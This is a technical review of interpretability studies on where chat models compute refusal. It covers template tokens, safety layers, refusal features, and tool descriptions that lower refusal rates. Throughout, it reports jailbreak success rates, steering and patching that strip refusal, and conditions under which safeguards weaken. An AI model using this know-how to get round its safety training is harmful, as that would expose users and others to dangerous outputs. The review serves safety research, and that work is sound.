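A head's attention weights add up to 1, so any attention the instruction loses goes to other regions. In Llama-3, 90% of the lost attention went to the template region, compared with 14% in Llama-2, where most of the rest went to the first token of the sequence. Heads often attend to that token when they have nothing to retrieve, a pattern researchers call an attention sink. Leong and colleagues treat the Llama-2 result as an addition to their account, but it looks more like an exception, because the first token comes before the request and can't carry any information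 about it.

The template region in this measure includes the last prompt token, so part of the shift could be that token attending to its own position, which adds no new information. Attention weights also show only which positions a head attends to, not whether the model uses the information from them.

### Swapping one region at a time

To measure use, Leong and colleagues patched activations. An attention head turns the activation at each position into a smaller vector, the value state, and adds up the value states in proportion to its attention weights. The experiment replaces these value states in one region at a time:

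1. The researchers process a harmful request and its harmless partner, and store the value states at every position before the last prompt token.
2. They compute the last prompt token of the harmful request again, using the harmless partner's value states for either the instruction or the template region. The other region keeps its value states from the harmful request.
3. They measure how far the last prompt token has moved towards compliance.
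4. They repeat this with more and more heads, starting with the most important. They rank heads by the effect of swapping both regions at once.

The measure in step 3 is a linear probe that projects the final-layer activation at the last prompt token onto a difference-in-means vector pointing from harmful requests to harmless ones. In five-fold cross-validation, it separated the two on held-out pairs with an average accuracy of 98.7%.

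To compare models, they express the effect as a share of the original gap between the two requests. If $m$ is the probe's compliance score, $x^-$ the harmful request and $x^+$ the harmless one, the normalised indirect effect of a region is

$$\mathrm{NIE}_R=\frac{m\big(x^-\mid \mathrm{do}(\mathbf v_R=\mathbf v_R^{+})\big)-m(x^-)}{m(x^+)-m(x^-)}$$

At 0, the swap has done nothing. At 1, the harmful request scores the same as the harmless one. (The paper prints the denominator the other way round, which would make a move towards compliance negative.)

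Swapping the template region in only a few heads had a large effect, while swapping the instruction region had little. In most of the models, a wide gap remained as the researchers added more heads. This lasting gap is better evidence than the large early effect, because the ranking of heads favors whichever region matters more. If most of the combined effect comes from template tokens, the heads that read from those tokens rank first.

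The patching result is not fully independent of the attention result, which weakens the comparison. The researchers swap value states but leave the keys, which help set the attention weights, as they were for the harmful request. For such requests, attention has already shifted towards the template region, so the swapped template states receive more weight.

The probe also separates harmful requests from harmless ones rather than refusal from compliance, so a swap could lower the harm score without changing the reply. This probably did not happen, because a similar intervention at the template positions while the models wrote their replies greatly increased compliance with harmful requests.

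### Why a relay would look the same

A more serious problem is that step 2 recomputes only the last prompt token. After the instruction's value states are swapped, the earlier template tokens still carry information from the harmful instruction. The swap therefore measures only the information that reaches the last prompt token directly from the instruction.

Suppose that a harm signal of strength $s$ forms in the instruction, that the template tokens copy it with strength $c$, and that the last prompt token reads both with weights $a$ and $b$. The push towards refusal is then

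$$r = a\,s + b\,c\,s$$

If $a=0.2$ and $bc=0.8$, swapping the template region removes 80% of the push and swapping the instruction removes 20%, even though the template tokens only copy from the instruction. If the model had recomputed the template tokens after the instruction swap, the instruction would have accounted for the whole effect.

The experiment is good evidence about how information about harm travels. In most of these models, it seems to reach the last prompt token mainly through the other template tokens. That doesn't support Leong and colleagues' stronger claim that the core computation of safety happens in heads that process the template region. Whatever the route, some part of the decision also has to appear at the last prompt token, because the model predicts the first word of the reply from there.

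Several of Leong and colleagues' other results fit a relay at least as well. They inserted the full activation from a harmful request into a harmless one, one layer and one template position at a time, and measured how much of the refusal score returned. The effect was strongest in middle layers, at positions before the last. They describe this as safety information moving through the template and becoming a decision at the final position.

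A small case study with Gemma 2 2B used a harmful and a harmless prompt that ended with the same quotation mark, inside the user's text. Patching at the quotation mark had large effects in the middle layers, much like patching at template tokens. The study tested only one pair of prompts, but the result suggests that an ordinary punctuation mark can play the same role as a template token if it comes late enough. The study connects this to earlier findings that language models store information about a passage at its punctuation.

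The template tokens probably carry information about an instruction's topic as well as its harmfulness. Under the generation-time intervention, a few replies included content unrelated to the request, and the opening words of one of these replies seemed to come from the harmless instruction that had supplied the value states.

### Controls that could separate relay from decision

The simplest addition would be to swap the instruction's activations at a given layer and let the model recompute the template tokens' activations from there. Comparing this with the original version, which keeps the template fixed, would show how much of the instruction's influence passes through the template. It would not show whether the model computes the safety judgement before the information reaches the template tokens or at those tokens.

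To separate those two possibilities, researchers could take a harmful request, set only the component along the harmfulness direction to its average for harmless requests at every instruction token, and compute everything after that as usual. If the model stopped refusing, the judgement would have come from the instruction, and the template would have relayed it. If it kept refusing, but complied when the researchers swapped the full activations, the template tokens would be using other information to judge harm. The harmfulness direction should be computed from requests with matching punctuation.

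In the reply-inversion task of Zhao and colleagues, a judgement added to the instruction with a vector could carry over to later tokens. The vector was artificially strong, so this doesn't prove that models do the same with ordinary requests. Llama-2 and Qwen2 also refused most harmful requests without any post-instruction tokens, which suggests that the decision doesn't depend entirely on those tokens.

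The pairs in this patching experiment also don't separate harm from refusal. A better pair would be two harmful requests with similar harm scores at the last instruction token, one that the model refuses and one that it answers. Researchers could then swap only the states at the template tokens. If this reversed which request the model refused, those states would contain information about the response that the harm score does not. The instructions could differ in length, because the template tokens would still line up.

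I think this last control would be the most informative, since it tests for a decision instead of a judgement of harm. It could show that both accounts are partly right, because the model detects harm in the instruction and selects its response after the instruction ends.

### From the template to generated text

Leong and colleagues tested whether harm is represented in a special way at template tokens by applying harm probes built there to the first 50 tokens of replies. The harmful replies came from successful jailbreaks, and the harmless ones answered harmless instructions. In Llama-3 8B, probes from the middle layers classified the replies fairly accurately, and their accuracy stayed steady across tokens. Probes from all five template positions gave similar results. This suggests that the model's representation of harm is not specific to template tokens.

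They then ran such a probe during replies and, whenever it detected harm, added the same vector to the activations to trigger a refusal. This lowered the success rate of PAIR, an attack that rewrites a request until the model complies, from 94.3% to 11.9% in Gemma 2 9B and from 56.6% to 16.2% in Llama-3 8B. The vector from the template can therefore influence refusal at ordinary reply tokens too. This makes it less likely that the representation is specific to the template, although it may still be clearest there.

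In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) tested how clear the safety signal is at the template tokens by moving them. They stopped a reply partway through, inserted the assistant header again, and compared the activations at the header with those at the last token the model had written. The inserted text is the full set of post-instruction tokens, including the end-of-turn marker, in Gemma and Qwen2.5, and the closing instruction tag in Llama-2.

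Linear classifiers were trained on about 30,000 conversations, sampled every 25 tokens up to 500 tokens into the reply. The models included Llama-2 7B, Llama-3.1 8B, Ministral 8B, three sizes of Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 7B, a distilled DeepSeek-R1 model and gpt-oss-120b. Classifiers that read the inserted header were more than 99.5% accurate on held-out conversations. Those that read the last generated token did consistently worse in every model family.

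In a two-dimensional plot of activations from Llama-3.1 8B, harmful and benign conversations overlapped at the start of the reply. As the reply went on, they became easier to separate at inserted headers but harder to separate at the last generated token. Leong and colleagues examined only the first 50 tokens, which may be too few to show this, and didn't compare reply tokens with a header at the same point in the reply.

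The header also changes what the model writes. Zhang and colleagues gave Gemma 2 9B the first 500 tokens of a harmful reply and counted how often it then refused. The last column shows how often a classifier at the header would have stopped the reply.

| Source of the requests | Refusal without a header | Refusal after an inserted header | Stopped by the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 0.4% | 90.8% | 100.0% |
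| JailbreakBench | 0.0% | 85.0% | 100.0% |
| HEx-PHI | 1.3% | 79.2% | 99.7% |
| StrongREJECT | 0.0% | 93.6% | 100.0% |

Inserting the header rarely makes the model refuse ordinary tasks. It led to refusals in at most 0.6% of cases on seven ordinary benchmarks, such as mathematics and coding problems, and in 6.2% on XSTest. The classifier stayed near 100% for harmful replies up to 2,500 tokens deep. Claude Sonnet 4, whose activations outside researchers can't read, refused in fewer than 25% of cases after 100 tokens of harmful text, but inserting a header raised the rate above 95% even after 500 tokens.

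### What the classifiers may have learned

According to the appendix of Zhang and colleagues' paper, the harmful continuations came from a GPT model that they had fine-tuned to be harmful, while the benign ones came from two public collections of conversations. A classifier could therefore get a high score by recognising the GPT model's style. The 500-token test doesn't rule this out, because its harmful texts also came from a misaligned GPT model.

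Other tests suggest that style doesn't explain the whole result. Gemma 2 9B wrote its own harmful replies when jailbreak prompts succeeded, and the classifier still cut the average success rate of four jailbreak methods from over 50% to 2%. The classifier also stopped only 0.4% of replies on XSTest. But the accuracy of more than 99.5% probably overstates how well the header separates replies by harm alone. Testing on harmful and benign continuations from the same model, on closely matched topics, would give a better estimate.

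The comparison with generated tokens is also uneven. The header token is the same in every example, while the last generated token could be almost any word, which adds variation unrelated to harm. Punctuation caused the same problem at the last instruction token. Zhang and colleagues partly controlled for this variation by inserting a line break, which is also the same in every example. In Llama-3.1 8B, header tokens gave a much clearer signal than the line break, so keeping the token constant can't explain all of the header's advantage.

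A single generated token may also summarize a long reply poorly. Information about harm could be spread over hundreds of earlier tokens and then collected in the header. Zhang and colleagues describe header tokens as aggregators, which is close to calling them relays. To test this, the classifier could be trained on activations averaged over the whole reply. If the average worked as well as the header, the header would be gathering information that the reply tokens already contained.

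### Do the tokens matter, or their place in the prompt?

These results rule out the idea that the position right after the user's instruction is special, because the header still works hundreds of tokens later. The line-break test suggests that the tokens themselves matter, since both insertions were at the same place. Even the word "assistant" without its surrounding markers gave a much clearer signal than a line break, and sometimes a clearer one than the final token of the full header.

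But inserting a header also marks the start of a new assistant turn, which is where refusals usually begin in safety training. A line break inside a reply only suggests a new paragraph, so the tokens and their function in the conversation changed together. In Llama-2, the closing instruction tag works even though it doesn't mention the assistant, which suggests that the function matters more than any particular word.

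Researchers could test whether the safety decision depends on the header's specific tokens or on its function of announcing a new turn. They could insert another model's header at the same point, which would announce the turn in tokens that the model had not seen in that role during fine-tuning. A strong effect would favour the function. They could also place the model's own header where no new turn begins, for example inside a transcript that the user asks the model to proofread. A clear refusal signal there would favour the tokens. The same question applies to the fixed tokens that end a reasoning model's thinking.

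The evidence is mixed on whether these tokens make the safety decision or only relay it. The distilled DeepSeek model refused less reliably after an inserted header, although the classifier still detected nearly all the harmful replies at that header. A separable harm signal at a token therefore isn't enough to show that the model decides there whether to refuse.

A test in Gemma 2, by contrast, gives the best sign so far that the header tokens add something that earlier tokens lack. Zhang and colleagues used a transcoder, a tool that breaks a model's computation into features, to follow seven features linked to refusal in layers 18 to 24. The features were almost inactive throughout a harmful text and became active at the inserted header, especially at the role word "model" and the line break after it. If the header tokens only copied a signal from earlier tokens, that signal would have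 to be present in the earlier tokens. However, the test used one prompt, and the transcoder was built for the base version of Gemma 2, not the chat version.

### What chat training adds at template tokens

*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) compares the base version of Gemma 2 2B, which has had no chat training, with the chat version at layer 13, the middle of the network. It uses a crosscoder, which learns one shared list of features, or latents, to describe the activations of both models. A latent is "chat-only" if it contributes almost nothing to describing the base model's activations.

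An earlier way of training crosscoders mistakenly marked many shared latents as chat-only. Using a method that largely avoids this error, Minder and colleagues found that 40% of the chat-only latents were active mainly at template tokens. Some chat-only latents responded to particular reasons for refusal, such as requests for harmful instructions or statements based on stereotypes.

The researchers then tested how much the template tokens matter for the output. They took the base model's activations at layer 13, replaced only those at template tokens with the chat model's, and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. Much of the difference from the real chat model's predictions remained, with a KL divergence of 0.239 over whole replies and 0.507 over the second to tenth tokens. The replacement still matched or slightly outperformed adding the more chat-specific half of the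 latents at all positions, which halved the divergence over those early tokens.

This result supports the view that template tokens are important in chat models, but it has the same ambiguity as the patching experiment. By layer 13, the chat model's template tokens already contain information from the user's message, so the swap brings in that information too. The effect may also have a simpler cause. Little in the base model's training rewarded learning what the markers mean, so the chat model's later layers may handle the base model's activations worse at those tokens than at any others.

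Chat training can change activations at the tokens between instruction and reply in ways that reflect chat behaviour in general, not just safety. *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly* (Nakamura, 2026) compares base and chat versions of Llama-3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 7B at the last prompt token, using the same template for both versions. The main direction of change had a cosine similarity of only 0.18 to 0.39 with the refusal direction, because harmful and harmless requests shared most of the change. After the average change for harmless requests was subtracted, the similarity rose to 0.77 in Llama, 0.86 in Gemma and 0.50 in Qwen.

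A large difference between base and chat models at a template token may therefore have little to do with refusal. Researchers could measure how much of the difference affects refusal by repeating Minder and colleagues' swap on harmful requests, with harmless requests as a control, and recording how the probability of refusal changes.

### Training can change how much the template matters

*DeShortcut-Align* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, September 2026) reports that reasoning models responded safely less often when the template was removed and the user's instruction stayed the same. The gap between responses with and without the template grew over roughly the first 40 steps of reinforcement learning, then narrowed. The researchers interpret the early gap as a shortcut, in which the model learns to connect the template with a safe reply before it learns to judge the request.

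Their remedy is to train the model to give the same safe reply when an attention mask hides the template tokens. After this training, models with 7 and 14 billion parameters lost up to 72% less safety when the template was absent. Since a model can learn to depend less on its template, the reliance that Leong and colleagues found probably comes from training and may vary between models. Leong and colleagues also say that some aligned models may not have it. But the mask covers the whole template, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the tokens after the instruction.

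The other paper, *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026), gives less direct evidence. It covers student models, which learn to imitate a larger teacher, and reports that fine-tuning with the chat template made both teachers and students less safe. In a test on 40 harmful prompts, adding the base model's refusal direction to students trained without the template reduced unsafe replies in all three model families. Those students evidently still responded to the direction despite being trained in a different format.

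Researchers could also use the attention mask on ordinary models, without retraining them, to help test whether the model decides to refuse at the post-instruction tokens or only relays information through them. They could hide the instruction from every post-instruction token except the last. If the model still refused harmful requests, it would not need the intermediate tokens to refuse. If it stopped refusing but still answered harmless requests normally, it would need those tokens at least to relay information, and the two-request swap could then test whether they do more than that.

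## Safety layers and refusal features located under one fixed format

Leong et al. and Zhang et al. compared or moved the tokens around the start of the reply. Other researchers keep the format and the token position they measure fixed, and search over layers or internal features. Some report a band of layers that matters most for safety, and others trace the features that contribute to the refusal direction. Either result could depend on which token the researchers measured.

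### Where the last token starts to differ

Li, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*, looked for the layers where a chat model begins to separate malicious questions from normal ones. They studied Llama-2 7B, Llama-3 8B, the first Gemma 2B and Phi-3-mini.

They put every question into the template of Alpaca, an early instruction-following model. The template opens with a sentence telling the model to complete a task, gives the question under an "Instruction" heading, and ends with "Response:", so the last prompt token is always the colon. All four models have native templates that differ from Alpaca's. The native templates of Llama-2, Llama-3 and Gemma end in a bracket or a line break.

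The method has two stages. In the first, the researchers record the output of every layer at the colon for 100 normal and 100 malicious questions. They then draw 500 random pairs of each kind and compare the angle between a normal question $n$ and a malicious one $m$ with the angle between two normal questions:

$$g^{(l)}=\operatorname{avg}\Big[\angle\big(\mathbf v_n^{(l)},\mathbf v_m^{(l)}\big)-\angle\big(\mathbf v_n^{(l)},\mathbf v_{n'}^{(l)}\big)\Big]$$

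Like other post-instruction tokens, the colon starts out the same for every question. In all four models, the gap $g^{(l)}$ stays near zero in the first layers, widens in the middle ones and then levels off. The base versions of Llama-2, Llama-3 and Gemma show no noticeable gap, so Li, Yao and colleagues conclude that safety training creates the safety layers.

The gap shows when a difference reaches the colon, which may be several layers after the model detects harm at the instruction tokens. Similarly, the base models may represent harm elsewhere without carrying that information to the colon, and *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* cites evidence that base models already refuse to a substantial extent.

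### Setting the edges of the band

In the second stage, Li, Yao and colleagues refine the band by multiplying the weights in a run of layers by a constant, such as 1.2, and counting how many of 721 harmless questions with alarming verbs the model refuses. They move the upper edge of the run one layer at a time, keep the position with the most refusals, then do the same for the lower edge. For Phi-3, they instead used a constant of 0.8 and looked for the fewest refusals. A constant of 1.2 later gave the same range.

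The table gives the resulting ranges, counting layers from zero. The last column shows where Arditi and colleagues found their refusal directions in the same models.

| Model | Number of layers | Safety layers | Layer of the refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 32 | 6–14 | 14 |
| Llama-3 8B | 32 | 6–12 | 12 |
| Gemma 2B | 18 | 6–11 | 10 |
| Phi-3-mini | 32 | 11–15 | not studied |

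In the three models that both groups studied, the refusal direction comes from a layer inside the band, near its upper edge. Arditi and colleagues used native templates and a different token in each model, so this is weak evidence that the approximate depth doesn't depend much on format. But the bands are wide and both methods tend to favour middle layers, so some agreement would be likely anyway.

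The exact edges are less certain. In Llama-2, scaling layers 9 to 14 gave 237 refusals out of 721 questions, compared with 227 for layers 9 to 13 and 218 for layers 9 to 15. These differences are small enough that a slightly different way of counting refusals could move the upper edge. The lower edge is much clearer, because adding layer 5 to the range reduced refusals from 297 to 189.

Li, Yao and colleagues take such a fall to mean that the added layer has little to do with safety and dilutes the effect of the others. It could also mean that the scaling has started to damage the replies. With a scaling constant of 1.5, Llama-3 answered a harmless question with repetitive nonsense, and such a reply wouldn't count as a refusal.

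### What happened with the native templates

Li, Yao and colleagues repeated the first stage with each model's native template. This was a real test of a second format, because it replaced the colon with a different last token. The curves changed only slightly, and the gap opened and levelled off at largely the same layers. The paper gives plots instead of a numerical comparison, but they support the claim that these models start to separate the two kinds of question at a similar depth in both formats.

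They also argue that the template can't affect the method, because an aligned model can always decide from the instruction alone whether to refuse. But Llama-3 refused far fewer harmful requests when Zhao and colleagues deleted the post-instruction tokens, so this claim is too strong. The second-stage results come from the Alpaca template, so the repeat doesn't support the exact boundaries of the safety layers.

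With the borrowed template and before any fine-tuning, the four models answered only 0.8% to 5.8% of 520 malicious questions, with Llama-3 at the top of that range. Llama-3's refusal rate fell much more in the test by Zhao and colleagues. Together, these results suggest that Llama-3 needs some sign that a reply should begin in order to refuse, but not necessarily its own header. The comparison is only tentative because the two groups measured refusal differently and Alpaca's opening sentence may also have increased refusals.

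The best evidence that the band matters comes from fine-tuning on harmless data, which can weaken a model's safety. In Llama-3, full fine-tuning raised the share of malicious questions the model answered from 5.8% to 44.4%. When the researchers kept layers 6 to 12 fixed, the share rose only to 9.6%. Fixing layers 13 to 31 instead gave 37.3%, even though it left far fewer layers free to change, so the protection depends on which layers stay fixed and not just on how many.

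This result doesn't depend on the exact boundaries of the safety layers. However, Li, Yao and colleagues used the Alpaca template for both fine-tuning and testing, so their result doesn't show how well the protection would hold in the native template, which most users would run.

### A later test of safety regions

In *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) tested whether methods like this one find the same part of a model when the dataset changes. They reproduced the first stage with ten sets of malicious questions. The gap followed a similar pattern each time, and its phases began and ended at similar layers.

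They couldn't reproduce the second stage. The original code for judging refusals was unavailable, so they tried keyword matching and a GPT-4 judge, which agreed closely with a human rater. Neither method matched the reported number of refusals for Llama-2, even before any scaling. On two other sets of harmless questions, Llama-2's refusals had several peaks, with upper edges at layers 16, 20, 24 and 29, while the original study put the edge at 14. For Llama-3, the peaks were at layers 13, 16 and 28 instead of 12. A single continuous band with a fixed upper edge should not produce this pattern.

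The study also covers three methods that look for smaller regions, such as individual weights or neurons. It measures agreement by intersection over union (IoU), the number of components found with all ten datasets divided by the number found with at least one. IoU was mostly between 0.28 and 0.72, and fell when the researchers removed components that also mattered for ordinary tasks. They conclude that current methods don't reliably identify one stable region.

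Low IoU across ten datasets can hide a fairly large common core, though. Suppose that all ten regions have the same size and that a share $c$ of each belongs to all of them. For an IoU of $J$,

$$J\le c\le \frac{10J}{1+9J}$$

One of the weight-based methods had an IoU of 0.29 in Llama-2 7B, so between 29% and 80% of each region could be common to all ten. The 80% figure applies if the remaining parts of the regions don't overlap at all. Each region held 1% of the weights, and ten random regions of that size would have almost nothing in common. The regions clearly change with the data, but the IoU alone doesn't rule out a stable core.

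Li, Su and colleagues varied the datasets and otherwise followed the original implementations, so their main comparisons don't test the effect of changing the template. For the two weight-based scores, datasets with more similar content gave more similar regions, with correlations of 0.51 to 0.77. These scores depend on how the model processes the whole prompt, so a new template could shift the regions too, which is a reason to test one.

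### Tracing the refusal direction back to earlier features

Safety layers show roughly how deep in the model refusal is handled, but not what the model computes there. *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal*, a forum report on a short research project, looks for earlier features that can increase activation along a refusal direction in Gemma 2 2B. The researchers computed this direction by difference-in-means at layer 15, on the last token of the model's native template.

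They describe earlier activations with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features from a long list. Each feature $j$ has its own direction $\mathbf d_j$. The tracing works as follows:

1. For a given prompt, they measure $m$, the component of the layer-15 activation at the last prompt token that lies along the refusal direction.
2. They compute the gradient of $m$ with respect to the activation $\mathbf h_i^{(5)}$ at layer 5, for every prompt token $i$. The gradient shows which small change at that token would raise $m$ most.
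3. They score each feature by how well its direction matches the gradients, summed over all prompt tokens:

$$s_j=\sum_i \mathbf d_j^{\mathsf T}\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial \mathbf h_i^{(5)}}$$

4. They add high-scoring features at layer 5 while the model reads the prompt, but not while it writes, and check whether it refuses.

They used three harmless requests that they expected the model to come close to refusing, though it normally answers all of them. For a request about a strategy for hugging someone, the top features included ones for sexual content, sexual violence and domination. The top features included death and infectious disease for a request about a laboratory experiment with bacteria, and scams and concealment for one about getting a client to pay. Features with strongly negative scores for the hugging request had friendly meanings, such as greetings and farewells.

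Adding the top features made the model refuse, and the refusals reflected the added concept. After the scam feature was added, for example, the model declined to explain how to scam people, although the user had only asked about payment. Randomly chosen features had a smaller effect on $m$.

This is good evidence that concepts of harm at layer 5 can cause refusal in this model, but weaker evidence of how the model normally decides whether to refuse. A gradient measures what would happen if a feature became stronger, so a feature can score highly even if it is inactive on the prompt. The model answered all three requests, so these features hadn't caused a refusal before the researchers added them. A reader also pointed out in a comment that a model may decide to refuse first and then write a justification, so the wording of the refusals is weaker evidence than the gradients.

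The results don't show which tokens the features act at either. The researchers summed the gradients over all prompt tokens and added the features across the prompt, so the effect could come from the word "hugging", the template tokens or both. They acknowledge that the sum may hide such differences. Reporting the gradients for each token would take almost no extra computation, since they are already available before the sum.

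The report covers one template and one reading position. Another template could change the direction at layer 15, how information reaches it, or both. The same layer-5 features might still rank highest, but the three examples don't show whether they would.

### Features shared by different kinds of refusal

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* also uses sparse autoencoders, but compares features at the end of the prompt. For each of 11 refusal categories, the researchers found the features that were active more often on refused prompts than on answered harmless ones, and kept the top ten. A small core of these features recurred across categories, while others belonged to only one or a few, such as replies that express confusion or disclaim professional advice.

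The researchers averaged each category's ten feature directions and added the result during generation. In Gemma 2 9B, this made the model refuse 71% to 100% of the prompts it should refuse and 65% to 100% of the harmless ones, depending on the category. Random sets of features had much weaker effects. The core therefore affects refusal, but increasing it doesn't make the model better at choosing what to refuse.

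The researchers read these features at position −2, which they call the token immediately before the response. In Gemma's native template, however, position −2 is "model", and a line break separates it from the response. Either they use "immediately" loosely or their prompt ends differently from the native template. In their refusal-direction experiments on Llama-3 8B, they read at position −2 in layer 16 for adding a direction and at position −5 in layer 12 for removing one.

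Comparing features near the start of the reply could make the core look larger, because the model is about to produce similar opening words for many kinds of refusal, and some shared features may reflect those words. Zhao and colleagues found that directions for different categories of harm were less alike at the last instruction token than the corresponding refusal directions were at the last prompt token. Repeating the feature comparison at the last instruction token would show how much of the core exists before the template begins. The researchers who made that comparison leave earlier positions to future work.

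A fixed list of refusal features may also be incomplete. In *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, Prakash, Yeo and colleagues searched Gemma 2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B for sets of features that the models need to refuse. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* reports that some of the refusal features they found stay dormant unless earlier ones are suppressed. If a different template weakened the usual features, these dormant ones might become active, and the model would still refuse, using partly different features.

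### Circuit tracing in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced refusal in a commercial Anthropic model. They replaced the model's feed-forward blocks with a more interpretable substitute containing 30 million features, and mapped how the features active on one prompt influence each other and the next token.

The researchers' main example of refusal is a request for an advertisement that recommends cleaning with two household products together. Mixing the products releases a toxic gas, and Claude declines, although it will advertise either one alone. They traced the refusal back from its first word, "I", and then tested the result by suppressing groups of features in the original model.

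They also traced 200 harmful prompts from SORRY-Bench and found several dozen features that often influenced refusals, including two connected groups. Features in the first group respond to particular dangers and are active mostly in ordinary text like that used in pretraining. They feed into a second group, whose features respond to many kinds of harmful request, typically when the human makes the request in a "Human"/"Assistant" conversation. Feature dictionaries trained only on pretraining data contained very few refusal features. The researchers therefore suggest that a model learns about separate dangers in pretraining, and that fine-tuning connects them to a general response to harmful requests.

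If this account is right, removing the conversation markers should weaken the general features but leave the features for particular dangers about as active as before. Lindsey and colleagues didn't report testing the same requests in another format, but they found that the features for particular dangers are active in ordinary text, which partly supports the prediction. The prediction also fits the evidence that models can represent harm in the instruction and still refuse less when the template changes.

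A second example was a direct request about a weapon. General harmful-request features were active in the instruction, on the word for the weapon. Other features related to refusal were active in the header, on the word "Assistant" and the line breaks before it.

The method can't fully explain how information gets from one to the other, because it takes the model's attention patterns as given. In another example, the model began to answer a harmful request and then refused at the start of a new sentence. Features for new sentences seemed to matter, but the researchers concluded that the most important part of the mechanism involved changes in attention that their graphs don't show. They say their graphs give satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

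### Which results have a second format

The table separates a repeat in another format from a repeat with other data or another model.

| Result | Format used | Second format |
|---|---|---|
| Layers where normal and malicious questions separate | Alpaca template, read at the colon | Largely the same layers in all four native templates |
| Exact edges of the safety layers | Alpaca template | None reported; a repeat with other judges and datasets failed |
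| Protection from keeping the safety layers fixed | Alpaca template for fine-tuning and testing | None reported |
| Harm-related features upstream of refusal in Gemma 2 2B | native template, direction read at the last token | None reported |
| Core of features shared across refusal categories | chat template, read at −2 | Not part of the main experiments |
| Specific and general harm features in Claude 3.5 Haiku | Human and Assistant conversation | No direct test; specific features are also active in ordinary text |

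Even the successful repeat changed several things at once, because moving from Alpaca to a native template replaced the last token, added turn markers and removed Alpaca's opening sentence, which works much like a short system prompt. The layers stayed largely the same, so none of these changes seems to affect their approximate depth much, unless the effects cancelled out.

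## Tool descriptions in the prompt and the refusal direction

A language model can call a tool, such as a web search or an email program, only if its prompt describes the tool. Giving a model tools therefore changes the text before the request, much as a long system prompt would. It also lets the model reply with a structured call for other software to carry out, instead of prose. In 2026, two research groups compared refusal with and without tools and tested whether a refusal direction found in one format also works in another.

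### Where the descriptions go

Qwen's *Function Calling* describes tool use as "essentially implemented using prompt engineering". The template turns a list of tools into text that a user could also write by hand. The online book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes training data with this list in a system prompt, but not all the models in the two studies follow that pattern.

| Model family | Where the tool list goes | How a tool call begins |
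|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | system turn | opening tag for a tool call |
| Llama 3.1 | user's message, before the request (the system turn also works) | opening bracket of a JSON object |
| Gemma 4 | system turn | marker for a tool call |
| gpt-oss | developer message, with an extra line in the system message | header naming the function, usually after some reasoning |

The rows for Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and gpt-oss follow the documentation of Qwen, Meta and OpenAI. For Gemma 4, Google's *Function calling with Gemma 4* shows where the tool descriptions go, and Google's *Gemma 4 提示格式* shows the form of the call. Gemma 3 has no system role, so a tool list written as a system-level instruction would go in the user's message. Neither study includes the full text its templates produced, so the placement is unconfirmed for the Mistral, Ministral and Command R models.

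Qwen3 has no default system prompt, so adding a tool creates a system turn. In Llama 3.1, the wording around the list of tools may matter more. Meta's format introduces the list with a sentence telling the model to respond with a function call. ricklamers reports in *Update for correct tool use system prompt* that Hugging Face's template also puts the list in the user's message. If that template includes Meta's sentence, a researcher who only wants to show Llama a tool also tells it to call one. Meta also warns that the 8B model can't reliably hold a conversation with tool definitions in its prompt, and advises removing them for ordinary chats.

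Adding tools to a prompt in the Qwen3, Llama 3.1 or gpt-oss format doesn't change the tokens after the request. Researchers can therefore compare the same last prompt token with and without tools, which they can't do when they switch templates.

### Five versions of each request

Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, used AgentHarm, a public benchmark of harmful requests that call for tools. They kept each request unchanged and varied the text around it:

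- **Reference:** a helpful-assistant system prompt, no tools, and a final instruction to answer in prose.
- **Agentic framing:** a system prompt that describes an autonomous assistant and tells it to use its tools, but lists none. The final instruction still asks for prose.
- **Tool exposure 1:** the same, plus descriptions of seven general tools and the tools the request needs.
- **Tool exposure 2:** the same as tool exposure 1, but without the sentence in the system prompt that tells the model to call tools.
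- **Tool action:** the agentic system prompt and the tools, with a final instruction to call them.

The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that each model refused.

| Model | Reference | Agentic framing | Tool exposure 2 | Tool exposure 1 | Tool action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 97.1% | 99.0% | 78.7% | 74.4% | 53.7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 96.8% | 96.9% | 81.1% | 73.0% | 29.5% |
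| Llama-3.1 8B | 94.1% | 96.3% | 55.1% | 39.5% | 9.6% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 89.2% | 97.4% | 71.5% | 64.2% | 60.7% |
| Ministral-3 8B | 72.5% | 80.6% | 64.2% | 53.5% | 45.4% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 93.5% | 94.0% | 87.1% | 85.0% | 78.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 94.5% | 92.1% | 85.7% | 79.1% | 67.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.8% | 98.1% | 88.9% | 82.6% | 79.4% |

Each rate averages three wordings of the final instruction, with eight replies to each request under each wording. The comparison uses only requests that don't hint at a particular tool. Rodríguez and colleagues don't give the size of this subset, but the proportions in their other experiments are consistent with a full set of 176 harmful requests.

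The agentic system prompt alone had little consistent effect. Showing the tools lowered refusal in all eight models, even though the final instruction asked for prose. Tool exposure 1 accounted for 35% to 88% of the total drop, and tool exposure 2 for 23% to 62%.

The measure of refusal changes after the first two conditions. A language model judged those replies, while in the tool conditions the researchers checked whether the tested model had called one of the target functions. If they counted every reply without such a call as a refusal, harmful answers in prose would count as refusals too, and the tool conditions would look safer than they are.

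### What AUROC measures

Rodríguez and colleagues estimated a refusal axis separately in tool exposure 1 and tool action to test whether the model represents refusal similarly across tool conditions. Each axis is the mean activation for refused harmful requests minus the mean for harmful requests the model complied with, at the last prompt token and the deepest layer they examined. To score each request, they computed the axis without that request, then projected the request's activation onto the axis.

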